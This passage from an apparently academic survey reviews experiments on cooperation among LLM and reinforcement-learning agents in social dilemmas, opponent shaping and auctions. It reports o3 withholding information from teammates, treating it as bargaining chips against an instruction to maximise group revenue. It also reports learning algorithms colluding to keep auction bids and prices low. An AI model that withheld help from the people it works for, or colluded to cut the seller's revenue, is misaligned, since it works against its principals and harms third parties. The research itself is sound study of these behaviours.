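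The other game is a Cournot market, in which each agent chooses how much to produce and a larger total reduces everyone's profit per unit. Two identical agents earn only 12.5% more by cooperating fully than in the Nash equilibrium, compared with 80% more for two bidders who both lower their bids to 0.1. Agents that cooperated to a similar degree in both games would therefore be responding to very different incentives. Groups of more than two agents approached the best joint outcome only if each agent could observe the others' individual actions and not just the total.

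Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 games of a collective-risk dilemma with five models. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player chooses from a menu of three amounts (0, 2 or 4 units) to put into a shared pool. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability.

A group does best by contributing nothing when the risk of loss is below one half and by contributing exactly the target when it is above one half. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each, an equal share of the target, at every positive risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which only cost them money.

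Neutral wording in place of phrases such as "climate account" and "disaster" did not remove these zero-risk contributions. A further sentence, which stated that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, removed most of them:

| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, own payoff stated as the goal | Risk of 0.1, same goal | Risk of 0.9, same goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
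| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when asked in separate calls whether contributing or keeping paid more on average. Yet under the original prompt, their contributions barely changed with the risk. Extreme risk aversion could explain steady contributions at positive risk, but not contributions at zero risk.

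Huynh, Pham and colleagues suggest that an equal split acts as a focal point, an answer that stands out without any calculation. But an equal share of the target, 2 units per round, is also the middle of the three options, so models may have chosen it for its position. Deleting the prompt's hints about an equal split did not reduce contributions, but 2 was still the middle option. A menu of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 would distinguish these explanations, because a model that favours an equal share would still choose 2, while one that favours the middle option would choose 4. A preference for the middle option can't explain every result, since Grok mostly chose 4.

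Whether a model reasons before answering may affect cooperation more than the answer format does. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, leaving others to fill the common pool. In the collective-risk experiment, Qwen and Grok ran without a reasoning mode. Comparing a reasoning model that chooses an amount with a non-reasoning model that chooses a label would therefore not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of format.

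### Free text

When models write freely, the experimenter has to decide what counts as cooperation. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) avoids part of this problem by having models write whole strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of single moves. The models can describe any rule, but each move it produces is either cooperation or defection, so the payoffs remain exact. A simulated evolutionary process then shows which strategies would spread. The researchers also checked whether the strategies behaved as the prompts had requested, and what happened when a strategy occasionally made the wrong move.

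Other experiments, like *Skill Issue*, combine free text with a menu. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), agents exchange messages and then answer only A or B.

When a move is written as free text, researchers have to classify it. An agent that writes "I'll lower my price once you have lowered yours" might be offering to cooperate, refusing to go first or stalling. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of matching pennies (a two-player game of pure conflict), has a similar problem in classifying the models' explanations. It uses keyword patterns and also assigns categories by reading a sample of replies. If two such methods disagreed, the measured rate of cooperation would depend partly on which one was used. This makes free text the hardest format to compare with the others, although it is the closest to how language models would negotiate.

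### Wording, payoff scale and option order

Differences between formats could also come from the way a prompt presents the game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines two descriptions of a game as payoff-equivalent if each action in one corresponds to exactly one action in the other and the payoffs are the same. Switching between such descriptions shouldn't affect how a model plays. Replacing "Cooperate" with "Circle" meets this definition, but replacing two options with eleven doesn't, because the actions can't be paired one to one. A model could therefore pass every test of rewording and still respond to a longer menu. If it fails those tests, the effect of a longer menu is hard to measure.

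Current language models often behave differently when the same task is described in another way, even if the payoffs are equivalent. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many payoff-equivalent descriptions of seven economic tasks, including a public goods game. They fitted a simple behavioural model to choices under some descriptions and used it to predict choices under another. It often predicted worse than a behavioural model fitted to the new description. Asking the language models to reason step by step helped on average, but not in every case, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did better than the other language models.

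The scale of the payoffs can change how models play even when the incentives stay the same. In experiments with scaled payoffs, Huynh and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o defected more when the numbers were smaller and Mistral Large defected more when they were larger, while Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. Misreading of the payoffs may explain some of this. In Vietnamese and with the smallest numbers, Claude seemed to maximise penalties it should have minimised.

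That remark may also explain why the paper's labels appear reversed. If the numbers in its table are penalties, Option A is the defecting move, as the text says, and the game has g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1. Reading the numbers as gains gives g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. A finer menu often introduces decimals, so a model may react to the decimals rather than to the extra options.

Models can also prefer a particular letter or position. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models gave too much probability to the action labelled A, even when A came second in the list. This bias largely disappeared when the prompt stated the model's beliefs about its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, A is always the cooperative move and comes first, so a preference for A would look like cooperation. The paper acknowledges that its main experiment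 did not test for this.

*Do Language Models Mix?* uses a better design, in which each letter stands for each action, and appears in each position, equally often. In one task, models had to choose an option with a given probability, and the order of the options mattered most when that probability was one half. Order may therefore matter most when a model has little reason to prefer one option, as is common on a menu of a hundred nearly identical amounts.

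### The closest existing test of menu size

No published experiment appears to report how much a model cooperates when only the number of options changes and the model and payoffs stay the same. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) comes closest. It gave seven models two one-shot dilemmas for groups of four. In one, players choose how much to extract from a shared resource, and in the other, how much to contribute towards a target of 60. One version of the prompt let the models name any whole number from 0 to 30, and another allowed only 0, 15 or 30. Only the line about the answer format differed between these versions.

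Montero-Porras and colleagues studied the effect of pre-filled defaults. They measured how much probability a model added to a value when the prompt had already filled it in. The increase was smaller with three options than with 31. In the extraction game, when the default matched the model's own favourite value, the increase was 0.25 with 31 options and 0.09 with three. They suggest that each option seems better justified when there are only three, so a default has less influence.

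Some of the fall may come from the number of options. With three options, a model with no preference already gives each a probability of one third, so a default can add at most 0.67, compared with 0.97 when there are 31 options. In the extraction game, four of the six defaults (11, 18, 23 and 26) are also missing from the short menu, so the averages may cover different defaults. Wording had larger effects than these. Llama 3.3 gave a default of 18 a probability of 0.99 when the prompt said it could change the value, and 0.00 when the prompt invited it to select whatever number it preferred.

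The runs without a default should contain the missing comparison, but the way the study recorded and filtered responses would complicate it. Montero-Porras and colleagues recorded only the five most probable pieces of text at each step and excluded cases where those five covered less than 90% of the probability. Five entries can cover a menu of three but may miss much of a menu of 31 if a model spreads its choices. The remaining cases on the long menu would therefore tend to be those where the model strongly favored a few options.

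The short menu also changes the equilibria of the extraction game. With all 31 options, everyone extracting about 18 is an equilibrium. With three options, the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises has one player extracting 30 and the others 15. If the other three each take 15, a player earns 12.75 by taking 30 and 12 by taking 15. If extraction differs between the two menus, players could therefore be responding to different incentives.

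Comparing separate papers can't fill the gap. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a limited resource. Larger models overloaded the system 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, while agents choosing at random with suitable odds would do so about 26% to 31% of the time. Agents bid low in the resource-allocation game, but that contrast may not be due to their being able to name amounts, because the studies differed in other ways. The bidding prompt recommended cooperation, while many of the requesting agents had personalities such as "contrarian" or "pessimist". The models and incentives also differed, since an agent gains from requesting a unit only if few enough others do the same. Even within one paper, games may differ in more than the number of actions, as with the two-action and four-action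 games of Tewolde and colleagues.

### An experiment that would isolate menu size

A clean test needs a game in which extra options leave the incentives unchanged. Suppose two agents each start a round with 100 points and name a number from a permitted list. An agent that names x while the other names y earns

100 − x + 2y.

If both name 100, each earns 200, and if both name 0, each earns 100. An agent that names 0 against 100 earns 300 and leaves the other with nothing. This is the neutral prisoner's dilemma from the theory above, with g = 1 and ℓ = 1. Four lists then give four menu sizes:

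- 2 options: 0 and 100
- 3 options: 0, 50 and 100
- 11 options: 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100
- 101 options: every whole number from 0 to 100

On every list, naming 0 is the most profitable way to cheat, and an 80% chance of another round is above both of the neutral game's thresholds, 1/2 and 2/3. All payoffs are whole numbers and follow the same formula on every list, so only the line of the prompt that gives the permitted numbers needs to change.

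The prompt should avoid words such as "cooperate", "give" and "share", but numbers aren't fully neutral, because a model may be biased towards large or round ones. In half of the games, the experimenter should therefore reverse the meaning, so that low numbers are cooperative and an agent earns x + 2(100 − y). The experimenter should also print the list in ascending order in half of the games and in descending order in the rest. Affonso randomises the order of the options in every round, and a label can change its meaning between rounds. Keeping the meaning fixed within a game would be safer here, because the model wouldn't have to translate the record of earlier rounds.

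Two extra conditions would help separate the effect of menu size from the effect of format. One would replace 0 and 100 with a pair of neutral letters, which would link the results to existing two-label studies. The other would describe the 11 options as "any multiple of 10 from 0 to 100" instead of listing them, to match the 101-option menu, which is too long to list.

The main measure should be the average cooperation level rather than the share of fully cooperative moves, because a model that picks at random averages 50 on every list, but its rate of full cooperation falls from one half to 1 in 101 as the list grows from 2 options to 101. The full distribution of choices is also needed, to show whether models favour the middle. Every list except the shortest includes 50, so if behaviour changes between two and three options and then stays the same, the midpoint is the likely cause. A list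 of 0, 33, 67 and 100, which leaves out 50, would test this.

Repeating every condition with a 20% chance of another round would show whether a shorter expected future reduces cooperation on all four lists. The four lists, two meanings, two orders and two continuation chances make 32 combinations. With 40 games of each, a model would play 1,280 games, or 320 per list. A difference of 10 points between two lists would then be at least 2.5 standard errors, even if every game ended at one extreme or the other. The experiment would need several models, each tested with its reasoning mode on and off if it has one.

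A scripted partner could help to show why a model cooperates. It would name the fully cooperative number in every round except one, when it would drop to no cooperation. This drop is possible on all four lists, so the model's responses can be compared directly across them. On the two longer lists, the partner could also drop by only 10 points. Models that ignore this small drop, match it or respond with a larger cut might look identical with only two options.

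## Cooperation that takes many steps to carry out

An agent can cooperate in a sharing game with one move, by naming 100 points, but in many real tasks no single move is cooperative. An agent that conserves a fish stock or hunts with a partner has to find a suitable way to act, keep it up over many steps and rely on others to recognise what it is doing. If agents cooperate less in such a setting, they may have less to gain from cooperating, be unable to manage it, or not see what the others are doing.

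### Payoff matrices estimated from trained policies

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) treated cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies. They trained pairs of deep Q-networks in two small grid worlds, where each agent chose among eight actions, such as stepping forward, turning and firing a beam.

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam at each other, and two hits remove a player for a set number of steps. Hits earn no points, but removing the other player leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. A wolf that catches it alone earns an individual reward. If the other wolf is close enough when the prey is caught, both earn a group reward.

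Leibo and colleagues estimated a payoff matrix for each game in four steps:

1. They chose a measure of behaviour. In Gathering, it was how often an agent fired while both players were active. In Wolfpack, it was the number of wolves present at each capture.
2. They trained policies under conditions that pushed this measure towards its extremes. In Gathering, they classed policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperative, and policies from worlds with scarce apples and long removals as defecting.
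3. They paired policies from the two classes and let them play whole episodes of 1,000 steps.
4. They averaged the total rewards to obtain R, S, T and P.

The result counted as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and players had at least one motive to defect: greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). This definition covers the prisoner's dilemma, where players have both motives, as well as Chicken, where they have only greed, and Stag Hunt, where they have only fear. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced all three types.

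A matrix of this kind covers only the policies that training happened to produce. Policies of intermediate aggressiveness belong to neither class, and T would be higher if the agents had learned a better way to attack.

### Scarcity, patience and difficulty

Agents in Gathering fired at each other more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, they hunted together more often when the group reward was larger and when the partner could be further away and still share it. Both results are what we would expect from the incentives.

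A higher discount factor, which makes agents more patient, makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it led agents to defect more in both grid worlds. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, attacking a rival is an investment, because the extra apples come only after the rival is gone. This doesn't refute the discount-factor test, which concerns whether retaliation can deter defection. But anyone who concluded from the small game that patient agents cooperate more would have wrongly predicted more cooperation in the grid worlds.

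Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how difficult each behaviour is. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes skill, whereas an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

The estimated matrix reduces the rich game to a choice between C and D by showing what an agent would earn if it had to pick one of two finished policies. This partly supports the argument that small games can still predict behaviour in richer ones. But both rich games contain prisoner's dilemmas, so a prediction based on the type of matrix would be the same for both, while changing the network size had opposite effects on behaviour in the two games.

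That test has a weakness because Leibo and colleagues did not match the two games' exact payoffs. Skill also affects the payoff matrix. If larger networks aim better, they earn more by attacking a peaceful rival, and a matrix estimated from their policies might correctly predict more defection. But a researcher would have to train the larger networks in the rich game before estimating that matrix, and would then already know how they behave.

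### Learning that anticipates the other agent's learning

A stricter test keeps the payoff matrix fixed and changes only how the agents learn. A naive learner adjusts its policy to raise its own payoff and treats the other agent as fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA, a method in which an agent also accounts for how its own policy affects what the other agent learns.

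Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected discounted payoffs. With step size α, the naive learner's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∂V₁/∂θ₁.

A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the payoff it will receive after the other agent has taken one naive step of size η. This adds a term to the update:

αη (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The expression ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy. The second derivative measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns. If agent 1 cooperates only with a partner that cooperates, agent 2 learns that cooperating increases its own return, and agent 1 benefits. The added term therefore pushes agent 1 towards reciprocity.

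Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral payoffs (g = ℓ = 1) and a discount factor of 0.96. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each outcome of the previous round. With payoffs scaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94, or 0.83 when they had to estimate the derivatives from sampled play. A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner earned 0.72 and its partner 0.46, so an agent can also use the method to gain more than its partner.

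The paper reports that 81% of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat, but its measure seems loose. It also counts 21% of naive learners as playing tit-for-tat. If a fifth of naive pairs had really cooperated that way, their average payoff would have been about 0.2.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to the Coin Game

The Coin Game turns the same conflict into a task with many steps. Two agents, one red and one blue, move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. To cooperate, an agent has to recognise the other's coins and leave them alone.

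Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its moves instead of reading its parameters. These percentages overstate cooperation, because an agent that ignores colour already scores 50%. If a share p of coins goes to the matching agent, the pair earns 2p − 1 points per coin, so shares of 80% and 60% earn 0.6 and 0.2 of the maximum.

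LOLA agents cooperated more than naive learners in both the prisoner's dilemma and the coin game, but the level of cooperation did not carry over. The coin counts also can't show whether the agents were reciprocating, because an agent that left the other's coins alone whatever the other did would score as well as one that reciprocated.

Some of the difficulty arises even in games simpler than the Coin Game. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) kept the prisoner's dilemma and its one-round memory but replaced the agents' table of five probabilities with a neural network. With the table, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat at every tested payoff setting that made the game a dilemma. With the network, they failed to learn it when the reward for cooperating was lower. Both versions had the same actions, payoffs and information, so knowing the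 exact payoff matrix was not enough to predict which outcome the agents would reach.

Zhao and colleagues traced the failure to LOLA measuring each step by the change in parameters, which means that two networks that behave identically can receive different updates. Their method, POLA, limits the change in behaviour instead. In the Coin Game, POLA pairs came close to the maximum joint payoff, while LOLA pairs in the same experiment soon learned to defect. Zhao and colleagues warn that their LOLA results are not directly comparable with the original ones. POLA agents also defected against a scripted player that took every coin, which is better evidence of reciprocity than the coin counts alone. However, POLA usually needs many simulated games for each update.

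### Reducing what an agent must know

Both methods also need information that a real counterpart would rarely provide. Researchers later tried to reduce this requirement. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that LOLA considers only the immediate effect on the other agent's learning. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) treats each choice of policy as a move in a larger game and learns by trial and error how those choices affect the other agent over time.

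Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, removed the simulated learning step altogether. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average in the same situation. Their method replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

A₁(t) + βδ [Σ δᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] A₂(t),

where the sum covers all earlier times k and β sets the strength of the effect. If play has gone well for agent 1, it becomes more likely to choose actions that are good for agent 2. If play has gone badly, it becomes less likely to. The formula does not require a list of actions, so it also works with continuous ones. With more than two agents, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows, it gains one such term for each other agent.

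Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, went further and let a training process discover the update rule itself. They call the result DUOS. They also compare what the methods need:

| Method | Information about the other agent |
|---|---|
| LOLA and POLA | Policy parameters or a model fitted to its moves, plus its payoffs and learning rule |
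| M-FOS | Its policy in matrix games, its rewards in the Coin Game |
| Advantage Alignment | Estimates of how valuable each situation and action is to it |
| DUOS | Only its observed moves, once training is over |

DUOS had the best average score in Lee and colleagues' tournament, which covered four two-action games and the Coin Game. They ran each established method with its original settings, checked it against earlier results where possible, and flagged any that failed.

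Changes to the games make progress hard to measure. Duque and colleagues describe a Coin Game with a penalty of 3 instead of the original 2. Two agents that take every coin lose a combined half point per coin in this version but break even in the original. In a negotiation game, they made both sides' private values public because their method would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over the standard learner they compared it with. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method works between parties that conceal what they want.

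### Unfamiliar partners and shared resources

Agents that learn together can come to depend on each other's habits. The tabular sellers of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso lost most of their collusion when matched with sellers they had not trained with. When cooperation takes many steps, habits can differ in more ways. In Wolfpack, some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Two wolves from pairs with different habits could both have learned to cooperate and still fail, because one would wait by the prey while the other waited at the meeting place.

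Duque and colleagues tested trained agents in the Coin Game against one player that always cooperates and another that always defects. The agents cooperated with the cooperator and resisted exploitation by the defector, but neither partner has habits that an agent could misread. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind, is a harder test because it places trained agents among players they did not train with. Duque and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results in one of its games, Commons Harvest, where agents that pick too much now reduce what everyone can pick later. The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference ran a similar test on language-model agents, which describe their actions in words.

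GovSim gives language models a shared resource, such as a fish stock, that collapses if they take too much. According to *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), prompting the models to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do makes their use of the resource more sustainable. The improvement alone doesn't show whether the prompt makes models more willing to hold back or helps willing models work out how much is safe to take.

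Agents can overuse a resource without failing to cooperate. In the resource game of Mori and Johnson, an agent earns 1 point if it requests a unit and the system has enough capacity, or if it stays out and the system overloads. Otherwise it loses 1 point. With three agents and a capacity of one, a single request gives the group a total of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Two requests overload the system and also give a total of −1. The agents were instructed to maximise their own payoffs, but in this configuration even agents maximising the group's total would have no reason to prefer one request to two.

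### Failing to help when helping is free

Yadav and colleagues removed the temptation to defect to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from inability to do so. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A scripted policy that always asked, answered and submitted on time completed 204 tasks.

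They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. To test willingness, they had a program make all the requests while an agent answered them. To test execution, they had a program answer all the requests, while the agent had to ask for the right pieces and submit its work. The first three columns of figures give completed tasks as a percentage of the scripted policy's total. The last column gives the share of the models' private notes that mentioned withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first.

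| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated | Notes on withholding or bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 0.1% |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 39.3% |
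| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 0.3% |

OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed most clearly. o3 did nearly everything right when a program sent the information, but did no better when a program made the requests. Its notes described information as bargaining chips, although the game had no trading. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for what it needed.

Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as unwilling, which is less convincing. Both completed far fewer tasks with automated requests than without them, so the automation must have made something harder. The program asked every listed holder for every missing piece in each round, and the number of messages may have overwhelmed the models. With automation, the share of requests that o3-mini answered fell from 95% to 77%, and the share of ready tasks that it submitted fell from 95% to 61%,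 so its decline was at least partly a failure of execution. GPT-5-mini answered only 45% of requests even without automation, which is better evidence that it withheld information.

All eight models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones. The method is more likely to remain useful than the ranking of these models.

### Separating incentives, difficulty and visibility

Yadav and colleagues' other tests come closer to changing one cause at a time. In one, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, compared with $10,000 for a completed task. This changed the incentives but not the work, and o3's average rose from 34 tasks to 100. Part of that rise may have come from the bonus reminding the sender to share, since an explicit instruction to ask, answer and submit promptly, with no bonus, raised o3's average to 63 tasks.

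Doubling the number of agents to 20 made the task harder without changing the payoff for helping. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% of the scripted total to 51%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 79% to 73%. The paper also reports that the share of ready tasks that models submitted collapsed, but its figures for 20 agents match total tasks divided by 400, a different measure from the one it used for ten. Zhao and colleagues isolate difficulty more cleanly by changing from a table to a network, but their comparison concerns how hard cooperation is to learn, not to carry out.

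The effect of visibility is harder to isolate in Yadav and colleagues' data, because their "limited visibility" condition deleted each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts as well as hiding the other agents' revenues and public system messages. Under this condition, Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks and GPT-5-mini 49% more, and either change could be due to the lost memory. Foerster and colleagues' comparison is better controlled. Their LOLA agents took 80% of their own coins when they could read the other agent's policy and 60% when they had to infer it, with no other difference between the two conditions. The best evidence on visibility of actions comes from Conjeaud and colleagues' pricing algorithms, which colluded far more when they saw a rival's current price than when they saw only an average.

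Changing the rules of interaction usually affects all three causes at once. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave language models the same values and costs under five sets of trading rules. Four buyers and four sellers could together gain at most 120 per period. They achieved 88.6% of this when a central mechanism matched sealed bids and asks, but only 56.4% when Chupilkin paired them at random and each side made one proposal.

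Random pairing itself causes part of that gap, because it sometimes puts a buyer with a seller whose cost is too high. If everyone had offered exactly their true value or cost, central matching would have achieved 100%, but random pairing only about 84% on average. The agents' own offers account for the remaining shortfall, which is about 11 points under central matching and 28 under random pairing. The experiment can't show whether the agents misjudged what the other side would accept or deliberately held out for a better price.

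## Auctions

In an auction, bidders submit bids, and a fixed rule determines who gets the item and what the winner pays. The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Bidders can cooperate by keeping their bids low, which counts as collusion because the seller receives less.

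A two-action dilemma leaves out much of how an auction works. Bidders can choose among many amounts, so one who breaks an agreement can outbid its partner by the smallest permitted step. Only one bidder gets the item, so colluding bidders also have to agree on who that will be.

Each bidder usually knows only what the item is worth to itself, which makes cheating and cooperation harder to recognise. Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction, each bids half its value. A bid of 0.2 could then come from a competitive bidder with a value of 0.4 or a colluding bidder with a value of 0.9.

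Low prices may also attract new bidders. If two bidders bid 0, an outsider can win with the smallest bid above 0, so the two must either bring the outsider into their arrangement or raise their bids.

### How the bid step affects collusion

As an illustration, suppose two bidders each value an item at 1 and meet in a first-price auction every round. They can bid 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on up to 1 − Δ, and a coin toss settles ties. If both bid 0, each earns 0.5 per round on average. A bidder that cheats by bidding Δ wins for certain and earns 1 − Δ once. Both then bid 1 − Δ for ever, which earns each of them Δ/2 per round. Collusion is at least as good as cheating if

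0.5 / (1 − δ) ≥ (1 − Δ) + δ(Δ/2) / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ (0.5 − Δ) / (1 − 1.5Δ).

| Bid step Δ | Profit from cheating for one round | Lowest δ that supports collusion | Additional one-shot equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | Both bid 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 | Both bid 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | Both bid 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.497 | Both bid 0.98 |

When bids can change only in steps of 0.5, cheating earns no more than colluding, so even bidders that ignore the future have no reason to outbid each other. Low bids under this rule would therefore not show that agents collude when they could earn more by cheating.

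The last column shows another effect of the grid. The single auction always has an equilibrium in which both bidders bid 1 − Δ and another in which both bid 1 − 2Δ. In the second, each bidder earns Δ on average and would also earn Δ by outbidding the other. With a step of 0.5, this second equilibrium is the collusive outcome. If the grid includes a bid of 1, both bidding 1 is also an equilibrium, with no profit. With three or more bidders, the equilibrium at 1 − 2Δ disappears because each bidder wins a tie less often and so gains by outbidding the others.

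Reducing a fine grid to two bids can make collusion easier or harder to sustain. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1 and an experimenter keeps only the bids 0 and 0.9. Cheating then earns 0.1, less than the 0.5 from colluding, so bidders have no reason to cheat. If the experimenter keeps 0 and 0.1 instead, cheating earns 0.9, but the harshest punishment still leaves each bidder 0.45 per round. Collusion then requires δ to be at least 0.4/0.45, or 0.89, compared with 0.47 on the full grid. The full grid includes both the bid of 0.1, which makes cheating profitable, and the bid of 0.9, which makes punishment severe.

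### Q-learning bidders

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning algorithms bid for an item worth 1 to each. Each algorithm chose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. It stored one value estimate per bid, kept no record of earlier rounds and was told only whether it had won. After a million auctions, the seller's average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions.

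The discount-factor test does not predict this difference. If bidders can see each other's bids, grim trigger supports the lowest bid when the discount factor is at least 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price auction. These bidders' discount factor was 0.99, above both thresholds. They also had no memory, so they could not follow grim trigger.

Banchio and Skrzypacz instead attribute the low bids to how the algorithms return to them after experimenting with higher ones. Suppose two algorithms both bid 0.30, and one discovers that 0.35 wins every time. The other starts losing, experiments and may also settle on 0.35. Each now wins half the time, but at a higher price. Their old estimates of the payoff from bidding 0.30 are still high, so both may return to it. In a first-price auction, a winner also learns to bid only one step above its rival, which keeps these adjustments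 small. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid does not affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by bidding lower.

Further simulations supported this explanation. Second-price bidders that started with low bids did not keep bidding low, and limiting the algorithms' experiments to neighbouring bids barely changed the results. But when Banchio and Skrzypacz made the algorithms favour low bids while experimenting, bids fell below the competitive level in second-price auctions too.

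Feedback about the rival's bid nearly eliminated the low bids. When bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won, they could update their estimates for all 19 bids after every auction. The estimate for 0.30 then fell as soon as the rival bid 0.35, and both bidders moved up to about 0.90. A bid of 0.90 is a one-shot equilibrium on this grid, since it equals 1 − 2Δ, although Banchio and Skrzypacz describe 0.95 as the only one and say the coarse grid kept bids at 0.90.

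More information had the opposite effect on Conjeaud and colleagues' pricing algorithms, which colluded more when they saw a rival's current price. These algorithms could base their next price on what they saw, whereas the bidders used the information only to correct their estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz acknowledge that the same feedback could help bidders collude if they had memory.

Adding bids that no bidder would finally choose also affected collusion. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added negative bids, which amount to staying out of the auction, the algorithms settled on the lowest positive bids more often. Against a rival that chooses at random, a bid of 0.05 rarely wins without the negative bids but wins almost 30% of the time with them. The algorithms therefore had more chance to learn early on that low bids could be profitable.

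In another simulation, the two algorithms also faced an outside bid that was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Their joint profit would be highest if both bid 0.5, but they mostly bid 0.6 or 0.65. Banchio and Skrzypacz say that this significantly reduced the gains from collusion. However, the pair's expected profit at a shared bid b is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.24 at 0.6. Most of their loss came from the outside bid, since without it they could earn 0.95 between them by both bidding 0.05.

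### Later tests of the low bids

Later work suggests that low bids depend heavily on the learning algorithm. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023) reproduced the original result, but the collusion was not robust when the Q-learners had different settings. It did not appear when Q-learners competed with other common learning algorithms. Bidders also did not systematically depart from equilibrium when their values varied from auction to auction.

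*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (2021) gives a similar theoretical result for algorithms that learn to avoid bids with a poor average record. If two bidders share the highest value, the proportion of rounds in which these algorithms play an equilibrium approaches 1. Two bidders with equal, constant values therefore don't necessarily learn to collude, even over a very long series of auctions.

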